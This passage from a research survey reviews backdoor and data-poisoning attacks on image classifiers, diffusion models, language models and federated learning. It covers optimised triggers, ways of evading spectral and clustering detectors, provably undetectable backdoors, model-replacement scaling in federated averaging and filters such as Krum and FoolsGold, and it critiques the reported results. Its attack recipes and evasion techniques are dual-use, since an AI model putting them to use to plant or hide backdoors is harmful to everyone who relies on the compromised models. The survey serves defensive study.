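Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, start from random noise but optimise it into one fixed pattern. Their attack, Eminence, is therefore a useful contrast to NoiseAttack. The triggered image is

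T(x) = (1 − α) · x + α · φ,

where φ is the pattern and α its weight. The attacker takes a public network, lets F(x) be the features it computes for an image, and adjusts φ to minimise the average distance

‖F(T(xᵢ)) − F(T(xⱼ))‖

between triggered images of different classes. Airplanes, frogs and trucks with the trigger then have similar features. Because no class is favoured, Feng and colleagues expect this cluster to lie in the sparse region between classes, where a few labelled examples can decide which class the network assigns to it. Their proof says that the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poisoned samples. It assumes that each sample changes the network independently and that the loss has a simple bowl shape, neither of which is true of deep networks in general.

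Feng and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the training set, or five CIFAR-10 images. When the attacker knew the victim's architecture, the attack success rate (ASR) on the standard ResNet-18 was 99.4% with wrong labels on the poisoned images and 99.8% with correct ones. They describe the ASR as above 99% on all the convolutional networks they tested, but their table includes CIFAR-10 results as low as 94.3%.

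They then varied the weight α from 0.05 to 0.2. The average ASR was modest at 0.05, rose sharply at 0.1 and 0.15, and was close to 100% at 0.2. Clean accuracy changed little. If the pattern and the photograph differ by 50 per pixel value (root mean square), weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 change the image by 2.5, 5 and 10, or about 40, 34 and 28 dB. These changes would be comparable in strength to white noise that ranges from hard to see to as strong as the second level in NoiseAttack.

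If the results hold up, a computed pattern needs far fewer poisoned images than a random one, since NoiseAttack averaged a 47% ASR at a poisoning rate a hundred times higher. However, Eminence uses a single fixed pattern, which a defender could try to reconstruct. On Tiny-ImageNet, the convolutional networks also lost 2 to 8 points of clean accuracy, although only ten of the 100,000 training images were poisoned. The proof predicts a loss proportional to the share of poison, so something else in the experiment probably caused the drop. The main results also omit the trigger's ASR on an unpoisoned network. An optimised pattern can fool a clean model by itself, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the success comes from the five poisoned images.

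### Hiding a pattern in a generator's noise

Noise has a different role in a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A user of such a model expects the input to be noisy. *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) describes TrojDiff, an attack from 2023 that replaces the usual noise ε with

(1 − γ) · δ + γ · ε,

where δ is a fixed trigger pattern and γ is between 0 and 1. The attacker trains the model to turn this mixture into images of their choice and ordinary noise into normal images.

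The strength γ involves a trade-off much like the one in NoiseAttack. A large γ leaves little of the pattern, so the model has difficulty distinguishing the mixture from ordinary noise. A small γ makes the trigger clear but can leave traces of it in the generated pictures. The mixture is also less random than ordinary noise, which has a variance of 1 here. At γ = 0.6, the random part of the mixture has a variance of only 0.36.

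### Denoising, compression and added noise

Miah and colleagues didn't test NoiseAttack against denoising, image compression or training with added noise. As of October 2026, there seems to be no later test of a noise-level trigger against these defenses and no independent replication of NoiseAttack. Hou and colleagues tested other attacks under Gaussian noise blurring on CIFAR-10. WaNet's ASR fell to 50% or below, while One-to-N, the input-aware attack and their own attack stayed above 50%. None of those triggers depends on the strength of random noise, so the results don't apply to noise-level triggers.

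Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours divides the standard deviation of white noise by three. Noise of strength 15 would become noise of strength 5, which might redirect the image to another target instead of disabling the trigger. However, the remaining noise would be smooth instead of white, so the network might not recognise it. Averaging also blurs the photograph.

**JPEG compression** divides the picture into blocks and rounds the strength of each wave pattern, called its coefficient, to a multiple of a step that is larger for finer patterns. White noise of strength s adds noise with standard deviation s to each coefficient. If the step is 50, a coefficient that would otherwise be zero stays zero unless the noise changes it by more than 25. A change that large almost never occurs at s = 5, but occurs about 1% of the time at s = 10 and 5% at s = 13. Compression should therefore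 remove most of the fine grain, but less of the coarse grain.

Defenders who add noise to inputs could activate the backdoor. Adding noise of strength 5 to a clean image of an airplane produces the trigger for "bird". Independent noise of strengths s and a combines to strength √(s² + a²), so adding noise of strength 12 to an image that already has noise of strength 5 brings the total to 13, close to the strength that best triggers "cat" at test time.

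**Adding noise during training** looks more promising, because many correctly labelled images then have as much noise as the trigger. Suppose the data contain 5,000 clean airplanes, 500 airplane copies with noise of strength 5 labelled "bird", and 500 with strength 10 labelled "cat". On each pass, the trainer adds more noise to every image, at a strength chosen uniformly between 0 and 15. About 333 of the clean airplanes then have a total noise strength between 9.5 and 10.5, along with about 107 of the "cat" copies and 38 of the "bird" copies. Most airplanes at that level now have the correct label, so a network that fits the data well should classify them as airplanes. This only helps against an attacker who supplies data, since one who controls the training schedule can leave out the extra noise.

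## Whether invisible triggers are hard to detect (2020 to 2026)

A trigger that people can't see isn't necessarily hard for a defender to find, although much of the work on faint triggers assumes it is. Many detectors examine a network's weights or the features it computes, and a trigger has to cause a clear change inside the network to change its prediction. In experiments since 2020, such detectors have found some invisible triggers easily and missed some visible patches.

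### Making poisoned features look clean

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, considered an attacker who controls training and can remove the difference in features on which spectral signatures and activation clustering rely. The attacker trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the features whether an image has a trigger. The main network f minimises

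loss(f(x), y) − λ · loss_D(x),

where loss_D is the discriminator's loss and λ sets its weight. The minus sign rewards the main network for features that confuse the discriminator.

The trigger was a visible white 4 × 4 square on CIFAR-10 images. When the spectral signatures filter used features from an ordinary network trained on the poisoned data, it missed 54 of 2,241 mislabelled images, and a network retrained on the remaining data had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5%. When it used features from the attacker's network, it missed 1,050 and the ASR was 97.3%. The filter removes about 46% of the target class, and removing that many images at random would have missed about 1,200 of the mislabelled ones. Activation clustering also failed with the attacker's network's features, with an ASR of 96.2% after retraining, compared with 1.9% when it used the ordinary network's.

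These results hold only when the defender uses the attacker's network. The filters still work with an ordinary network trained on the poisoned data. Pruning is the more relevant defence for a customer who has only the finished model, but Tan and Shokri found that removing the backdoor completely this way reduced one network's accuracy to 20%.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, considered an attacker who only supplies data. This attacker gives some triggered images the target label and leaves the correct labels on others. The trigger alone therefore doesn't predict the target class, so the network can't rely on one strong response to it. The attacker also weakens and varies the trigger in the training images, so their features are less likely to form a cluster. At test time, the attacker uses the full trigger, which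 is strong enough to outweigh the correctly labelled examples.

Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, or 0.3% of the training set, for each attack. For their own attacks, shown in the last two rows of the table, this count excludes triggered images that keep their correct labels. They ran four defences that look for separate groups of features. The strongest was SPECTRE, a later method based on robust statistics. The table also gives silhouette scores, where a value near zero means poisoned and clean features overlap. The TaCT attack's trigger works only on chosen source classes.

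| Attack | ASR, no defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| Blended pattern | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.26 |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Input-aware | 97.5% | 99.8% | 7.7% | 0.44 |
| Label-consistent | 93.6% | 100% | 1.6% | 0.40 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
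| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

ISSBA's trigger was meant to be invisible, yet SPECTRE found every poisoned image. Adap-Patch uses patches that people can see at test time, and SPECTRE found none of its poisoned images. The result also depends on the detector. Activation clustering found no ISSBA images, so a test with that defence alone would have made ISSBA look as well hidden as Adap-Patch.

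As Qi and colleagues added more correctly labelled triggered images to Adap-Blend, SPECTRE found less of the poison, but the ASR fell from 89.0% to as low as 56.5%. Both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images. When the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best boundary through the features, they could still see a difference between poisoned and clean images. They leave open whether an attacker who only supplies data could remove this difference entirely.

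### Ten attacks measured in pixels, features and parameters

Tajalli and colleagues measured how much evidence, which they call a footprint, ten attacks leave in the image, the network's features and its parameters. They trained 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette (ten classes of larger photographs), using one or two poisoning rates per attack. They also trained some of the attacks on VGG16 and on a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into squares and relates them to one another.

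They ranked the footprints within each dataset on a scale from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). The table gives each attack's average, starting with the smallest footprint in pixels:

| Attack | Family | Pixels | Features | Parameters | Trigger | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Imperceptible | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 | Colour rounding | Training |
| DFBA | Supply-chain | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 | Patch | Finished model |
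| WaNet | Imperceptible | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | Warp | Training |
| BadNets | Patch or blend | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 | Patch | Data |
| Grond | Clean-label | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | Computed pattern | Training |
| Adap-Patch | Adaptive | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 | Patches | Data |
| Blended pattern | Patch or blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | Blended image | Data |
| Adap-Blend | Adaptive | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Blended image | Data |
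| DFST | Supply-chain | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 | Style filter | Training |
| Narcissus | Clean-label | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 | Computed pattern | Data |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in pixels, but its footprints in features and parameters are about as large as those of BadNets. Adap-Patch has the smallest footprint in features, and Grond has the smallest in parameters.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results, including two measures of a network's channels. Sensitivity is an upper bound on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input, and the table gives the largest value in any layer. Trigger response is how much the trigger changes a channel's output in the last convolutional layer. The last three columns use a 5% poisoning rate, except for DFBA, which poisons no data.

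| Attack | ASR, 5% poison | ASR, 0.3% poison | PSNR at test time | Silhouette score | Sensitivity | Trigger response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 25.8 dB | 0.51 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Blended pattern | 99.8% | 94.8% | 21.0 dB | 0.47 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 95.3% (at 2%) | 31.5 dB | 0.38 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 69.5% (at 2%) | 40.5 dB | 0.50 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
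| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 92.2% | 18.2 dB | 0.25 | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 87.9% | 20.9 dB | 0.23 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 98.9% | 14.9 dB | 0.49 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 76.6% | 30.7 dB | 0.44 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| DFST | 100% | 100% | 14.0 dB | 0.52 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| DFBA | 100% | 100% (no poison) | 25.3 dB | undefined | 17.8 | 413 |

At 5% poison, BppAttack's trigger is almost 15 dB fainter than the BadNets patch, but its silhouette score is nearly the same. Either channel measure easily reveals the single channel that DFBA alters in each layer. An unpoisoned network had a sensitivity of 6.1, so most of the other attacks are close to normal on that measure. Small differences mean little, because sensitivity varied by about 17% when Tajalli and colleagues retrained the same attack from different random starting weights.

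Some of these triggers are much fainter in the training images than at test time. In training, the PSNR is 24.2 dB for Narcissus and 28.7 dB for Adap-Patch, about 10 dB higher than the test-time values in the table.

Tajalli and colleagues used rank correlations to test whether the measures agree. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the attacks in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in reverse order. Pixel measures agreed well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.66. The average was −0.11 between pixel and feature measures, and −0.24 between pixel and parameter measures. They describe this as a trade-off in which attacks that are harder to detect in one place tend to be easier to detect in another. However, when they allowed for the similarity between models with the same attack, the 95% intervals for both negative averages included zero. The evidence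 is stronger that a trigger's faintness is a poor guide to changes elsewhere in the network than that making a trigger fainter makes the backdoor easier to find there.

A large footprint also doesn't mean that a defender can find the backdoor. Sensitivity is the only measure that a defender can compute from the weights alone. The others require clean images and either the trigger or a list of the poisoned samples, which an evaluator has but a defender usually doesn't. SPECTRE's success against ISSBA is more direct evidence that a defender can find a backdoor, because SPECTRE doesn't require the trigger.

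None of the ten attacks uses white noise as its trigger, so these measurements don't establish how detectable NoiseAttack is. Like Adap-Blend, NoiseAttack includes many triggered images with correct labels, which might reduce the separation between features. But the network has to distinguish two noise levels, so some part of it must respond to the noise level. Measuring silhouette scores and trigger responses for NoiseAttack would be a simple way to find out which effect is larger.

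### Why a failed attack looks stealthy

If a network hasn't learned a trigger, it processes a frog image with the trigger much like any other frog image. The features and channels barely change, so most of the measures show only a small difference. An attack that fails completely can therefore look better hidden than one that works.

WaNet and BppAttack show this on the vision transformer, again with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned:

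| Attack | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, VGG16 | ASR, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |

BppAttack's 3.5% is close to the rate expected without a backdoor. The transformer classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, so if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would put about 2.3% of images from other classes in the target class anyway. The distance between the features of triggered and clean images was also much smaller on the transformer than on ResNet-18, falling from 1.91 to 0.02 for BppAttack and from 1.83 to 0.29 for WaNet. By this measure, the two attacks that failed most clearly were also the stealthiest on the transformer.

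Tajalli and colleagues don't establish why these attacks failed. The transformer may be less sensitive to small warps and colour changes, but even the unpoisoned version was only 80.6% accurate, compared with 94.7% for ResNet-18, so a better-trained transformer might learn the triggers.

Tajalli and colleagues removed the 15 models with an attack success rate below 60% and repeated the ranking, to check that failed attacks weren't responsible for their main result. BppAttack, Adap-Patch and Grond still had the smallest footprints in pixels, features and parameters. With a limit of 80%, only one Adap-Patch model and one Grond model remained, so they retrained each 14 times. The 15 Adap-Patch runs had silhouette scores between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 models with four other attacks was 0.37.

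That comparison favours Adap-Patch because its models had 0.3% poison and the other 28 had 5%. In the main CIFAR-10 results, reducing the rate from 5% to 0.3% lowered the silhouette score of the blended pattern from 0.47 to 0.28 and that of Narcissus from 0.49 to about zero. Narcissus still had an ASR of 98.9%. Using less poison can therefore do a lot to hide an attack's features, even if the attacker didn't design the attack to hide them.

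### When a trigger is also a natural feature

Experiments can show only how well particular detectors work against particular attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues more generally that a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature.

One experiment pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to a photograph of something else made the model more likely to predict "cat". A clean dataset could also contain photographs of cats wearing hats. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make a classifier trained on unmodified ImageNet data predict "tennis ball", because of how that class looks in the dataset. By most definitions, the ball is a backdoor trigger.

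Every defence therefore needs an assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it. Defences that rely on poisoned and clean images having separate features can fail against attacks like Adap-Patch, and those that rely on the trigger being small can fail against the hat. Others rely on poisoned images not helping the model classify clean ones, but poisoned images with correct labels may help.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with some feature when exactly k training images have that feature. Its strength is

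s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such image. A trigger usually has high strength because a few poisoned images are enough to change the model's predictions. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

To estimate the strength of a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10 images, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the poisoned data. Most defenders don't have nearly enough computing power for that, so the proposed detector uses an approximation that requires less computation. The proposal makes detection possible again, with a mathematical guarantee if the assumption holds.

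The impossibility argument applies to a detector that must work for every possible trigger without using any knowledge of the data. Defenders nearly always have some such knowledge, so the argument doesn't show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable in practice. For example, they know that a frog isn't a truck, so a set of frog images labelled "truck" and marked with the same square is suspicious in a way that cats in hats are not.

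### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger impossibility result for a much more powerful attacker. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

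Formally, the honest training procedure produces a classifier h. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a key, and a second procedure, Activate, uses the key to change any input x into a nearby input for which

h̃(Activate(x, key)) ≠ h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h. As is standard in cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

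Their first construction works on any model but is undetectable only to someone who can query the model without seeing inside it. It uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, and when an input contains a valid signature, the model returns the output the attacker chose. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ would require forging a signature. Seeing other backdoored inputs doesn't help an outsider make a new one. The backdoor also survives further training by gradient descent.

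The second construction is undetectable even to someone with the complete model and its training data, but it works only for certain simple learning methods. One is random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws random features and then learns how to combine them. The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data, but replaces the random numbers with specially chosen ones that look random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that detecting the difference would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. They give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random features.

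A customer could respond by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This helps if the customer is buying computing power, but less if the company's expertise includes designing the procedure.

Later work extends the idea to more kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers networks that the attacker has obfuscated, meaning rewritten to hide how they work while keeping their behaviour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the strong form of obfuscation that such constructions rely on far from practical. It also points out that Goldwasser and colleagues don't analyse whether someone without the key could find equally effective adversarial examples. If they could, the key would give its holder little extra power.

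### Why the cryptographic proof doesn't cover poisoned data

Both of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions need an attacker who can modify the model or choose the random numbers used in training. Someone who only contributes a few hundred images can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues write that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral defences have been successful. Adap-Patch weakens that argument because it evaded two of those defences, but this does not prove that no efficient detector exists.

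Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a better reason to treat the two cases separately. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule V that decides which inputs count as triggered, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. If training on m labelled examples produces a model that follows V, a defender with m such examples can learn V by running the same training procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn V, the victim's training can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

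Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the secret key was a list of weights. The rule multiplied each number by its weight, added the products and checked whether the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. When the key selected one of the 16 numbers, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When all 16 weights were random, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, or chance. The attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on their training examples, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

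The proof has important limits for image backdoors. It requires training examples from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor, which excludes attacks that use a weaker trigger in training than at test time, such as Adap-Blend and Narcissus. Clean-label attacks pass information through the altered pixels as well as the labels.

The proof also covers reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and it applies only if the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are often the hardest part to get. In another experiment, Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing method that searches a language model for its trigger. These examples were as useful as ones with the true labels when the trigger required one or two particular strings, but when it required ten, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule with 95% accuracy, even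 with 10,000 examples.

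## Backdoors in federated learning (2018 to 2026)

In federated learning, the server has no access to the clients' training images, so it can't use spectral signatures, activation clustering, Anti-Backdoor Learning, DBD or any other defence that needs the training set. Having clients filter their own images wouldn't help, because honest clients' images are already clean and a malicious client has no reason to remove its poisoned ones.

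The server can still examine the updates. If it has some clean images, it can also run Neural Cleanse on the global model or fine-tune it, as it could with a downloaded model. But some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, note that this removes the signal most server-side filters depend on.

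*From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls a malicious client an active or "Byzantine" adversary, meaning that it can depart from the agreed procedure in any way.

### Overwriting the model in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that a single client can replace the global model with its own. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and client 1 is malicious. Federated averaging gives

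w_new = w + (1/10) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀).

The attacker has trained a backdoored model X. Sending the plain difference X − w would move the global model only a tenth of the way to X, and honest training would soon undo that. The attacker therefore multiplies the difference by a factor γ, so that

w_new = w + (γ/10) · (X − w) + (1/10) · (Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀).

When γ = 10, the first two terms add up to X, and

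w_new = X + (1/10) · (Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀).

For example, a single weight might be 0.50 in the global model and 0.80 in X, while each of the nine honest clients submits an update of +0.01. Without scaling, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.009 = 0.539. With γ = 10, it is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.009 = 0.809. The attack works best late in training, when the honest updates are small, so the new model is almost exactly X.

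Four attackers who all send the same X need to scale it by a factor of only 2.5 each. Scaling may be unnecessary if the server weights clients by how much data they claim to have. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out this flaw in Multi-Metrics, a filter that accepts the dataset sizes that clients report. A malicious client that passes the filter can claim a huge dataset and dominate the average.

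A server can easily notice an update ten times longer than necessary, and capping the length of every update limits an attacker to roughly the influence of an ordinary client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated these defenses with a variant called constrain-and-scale. The attacker adds a term to its training loss that penalizes unusual updates, then scales its update only up to the expected limit.

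### Making a backdoor last

Once the attacker stops taking part, honest training gradually overwrites the backdoor. In one of Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a single attacker who didn't scale its updates reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 51.5%. After 100 rounds with only honest clients, the ASR had fallen to 17.2%.

An attacker can make a backdoor fade more slowly by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely have, which *Attack of the Tails* (2020) calls edge cases. For example, an attacker might collect photographs of aircraft in one airline's colours and label them "truck". Nothing is added to the photographs, and honest training seldom corrects the label because few clients have similar pictures. However, the backdoor works only on this narrow group of inputs, so it can't make the model classify an arbitrary image as a truck.

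*Neurotoxin* (2022) instead chooses which parameters to change. The attacker finds the parameters that a recent honest update changed most. During malicious training, the attacker sets the gradient to zero for those parameters and plants the backdoor in the rest. If honest clients keep changing mostly the same parameters, they will barely change the ones that hold the backdoor.

Lian and colleagues tried a version that protected the 5% of parameters with the largest changes, but it didn't help. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 8.3 points below the plain attack's when the attack ended and 3.8 points below after another 100 rounds. Both attacks kept about a third of their initial success. Lian and colleagues caution that their adaptation may do worse than the tuned original because they estimated u from the previous global update instead of from clean data.

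Two attacks from 2023 optimise the trigger as well. A3FL assumes the worst case, in which the other clients are actively trying to remove the backdoor. The attacker trains a second model f′ to give triggered images their correct labels, then adjusts the trigger T to minimise

loss(f(T(x)), t) + λ · loss(f′(T(x)), t),

where f is the current global model and λ sets the weight of the second term. A trigger that still fools f′ should survive ordinary honest training. IBA learns a trigger that is hard to see, implants it gradually, and directs the poison towards parameters that the main task rarely changes. It therefore combines the faint triggers of centralised attacks with an idea close to Neurotoxin's.

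### Splitting the trigger

In *DBA* (2020), Xie and colleagues split a trigger into four small bars and gave one to each of four malicious clients. Each client trained on images with its own bar, and the attacker later used all four together. Xie and colleagues reported that this attack was more effective, longer lasting and harder to detect than having a single client train on the whole trigger. Many later attacks use the same idea, and researchers now routinely test federated defences against it.

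But the comparison changes two things at once, because the distributed attack also has four times as many attackers. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers. They then made the comparison themselves in 875 runs, 20 of which didn't finish. Within each comparison, the runs used the same clients, data and random selection of clients.

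In the main experiment, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random in each round, and the attack lasted 200 rounds. The malicious clients didn't scale their updates. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attackers | ASR when the attack ends | ASR 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| One, whole trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four, whole trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |
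| Four, two overlapping pieces each | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Going from one attacker to four adds about 36 points, mostly because four attackers contribute about 80 malicious updates over 200 rounds, while one contributes about 20. Splitting the trigger makes no difference at first and subtracts about 10 points later.

Lian and colleagues measured the effect of adding attackers in 30 settings. It raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every repetition, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points wherever the split and whole triggers had the same amount of tuning. On two small networks, splitting at first seemed to lower the ASR by up to 56 points, but they had chosen the length of malicious training to suit the whole trigger. When they picked the best of three lengths for each version, the split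 trigger did at least as well as the whole one.

They also reproduced the set-up in which DBA had looked strongest, where attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers who each used one piece of the trigger had an ASR 8.5 points higher than one attacker who had sent a single update, which matches the advantage that Xie and colleagues reported. However, four attackers who each used the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that lone attacker. A lone attacker who sent four updates was 6.1 points behind the four with the whole trigger, but still ahead of the four with pieces.

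### Where the pieces go, and what the model learns

Splitting the trigger does help when the pieces are far apart. DBA places its bars within a few pixels of each other. When Lian and colleagues moved them to the four corners of the image, the split trigger's ASR after 100 honest rounds rose by 28.5 points, to about 72%, while the whole trigger's rose by only 2.3 points, to about 55%. The split trigger also outperformed the whole one in every repetition on a second network, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and on German traffic signs, though by less than three points on the signs.

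This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the number of attackers. Lian and colleagues added the corner tests after seeing their main results, with only five repetitions per setting. Moving the pieces to the corners changes both how far apart they are and where they are in the image, so it isn't clear which one matters.

Training a model on separate pieces of a trigger doesn't make the backdoor depend on the whole trigger. In the main experiment, the best single piece typically had 86% of the whole trigger's attack success rate (ASR), and in 19 of 60 models, one piece alone had an ASR of at least 80%. In models trained on the whole trigger, the best single piece typically had 19% of the whole trigger's ASR, and no single piece reached an ASR of 80%. None of the models needed all four pieces.

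A defence could therefore remove the whole trigger and leave a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues looked at 15 papers that used DBA in their tests, including 11 on defences, and none had checked for this. When they repaired CIFAR-10 models with Neural Cleanse and 100 clean images, every repair that removed the whole trigger also removed the pieces. The repair was much less complete for triggers in the corners, where the ASR was still 58.4% for the split version and 35.4% for the whole one. It also lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

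### Objects, colours and fractals

Most federated attacks use patches, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already used natural features such as the green paint of a car. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, return to natural triggers and test them against newer filters. Their attack, SABLE, uses an image-editing model to put sunglasses on faces or a small blue cap above a stop sign. The attacker keeps both the original and the edited version of many images and trains on

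loss = classification loss + λ₁ · max(0, m − ‖h(x) − h(T(x))‖²) + λ₂ · (distance from the global model)².

h(x) is the feature vector that the network computes for an image x, and m is a margin. The middle term pushes the features of the two versions apart, which makes the trigger easier to learn. An attacker who poisons a central dataset would usually avoid this separation, but in federated learning the server has no images to check for it. The last term keeps the update close to updates that a filter would accept.

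Herath and colleagues report high attack success rates with plain averaging and against four defences, including FLAME and Multi-Krum. They conclude that tests with synthetic patches can make a defence look stronger than it is.

The colour of the object matters too. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, trained a model to classify hair colour with ten clients, two of them malicious. They put black or white masks and sunglasses on the faces and left everything else the same. The table gives the ASRs for a standard attack and for SABLE with a server-side defence:

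| Object and target class | Standard, black object | Standard, white object | SABLE and defence, black object | SABLE and defence, white object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, blond hair | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Mask, black hair | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses, blond hair | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses, black hair | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

In all eight comparisons, the object closer in colour to the target hair did better. Herath and colleagues report a benefit of about 3 to 7 points, but in the table it ranges from 2.8 to 14.3. The largest gap is unreliable because the 71.8% result has a standard deviation of 35 points. A white mask might also push a hair-colour classifier towards "blond" without any backdoor, much as Narcissus reinforces the natural features of its target class.

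Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, use a fractal, a pattern that repeats itself at several sizes and so spreads its energy over many frequencies. If X(ω) and Φ(ω) are the strengths of the image and the pattern at frequency ω, the triggered image has the spectrum

X(ω) + β(ω) · Φ(ω),

where β(ω) sets the strength of the trigger. The theory is that networks with shortcuts between layers, such as ResNet-18, preserve a pattern of this kind better than others do. With 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the ASR on a vision transformer was only 76.0%.

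Wang and colleagues also measured the ASR on ResNet-18 when the server adds privacy noise. It fell from 89.2% without noise to 70.1% at a noise level of 0.05, 58.7% at 0.10 and 37.8% at 0.20. They don't report clean accuracy at these levels, so it is unknown how much the noise reduces it.

The attack may also succeed less often in practice than the reported 89.2%. It ranks clients by how strongly their models respond to the fractal and attacks through the highest-ranked ones. Wang and colleagues describe the server sending out the images for this ranking, but an attacker doesn't normally control the server. Without the ranking, the ASR was 68.3%. The paper's conclusion also describes a different attack with different results, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

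### Four filters

A server that sees individual updates can try to leave out the malicious ones or reduce their weight. The best-known filters are based on different assumptions about what distinguishes a malicious update.

**Krum** (2017) assumes that honest updates lie close together. With n clients, of which at most m are malicious, it gives client i the score

score(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − m − 2 updates Δⱼ nearest to Δᵢ.

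In Krum, the server uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Krum requires 2m + 2 < n, where m is the number of attackers and n is the number of clients, so with 20 clients it can allow for at most eight attackers.

**FoolsGold** (2018) assumes nearly the opposite, that honest clients differ and attackers resemble one another because they share a goal. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds to get a history Hᵢ. Leaving out some rescaling, client i then has the weight

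1 − max cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ), taken over all other clients j,

where the cosine is 1 for two histories that point in the same direction. Two attackers with identical aims get weights near zero. A lone attacker has no twin and may keep its full weight.

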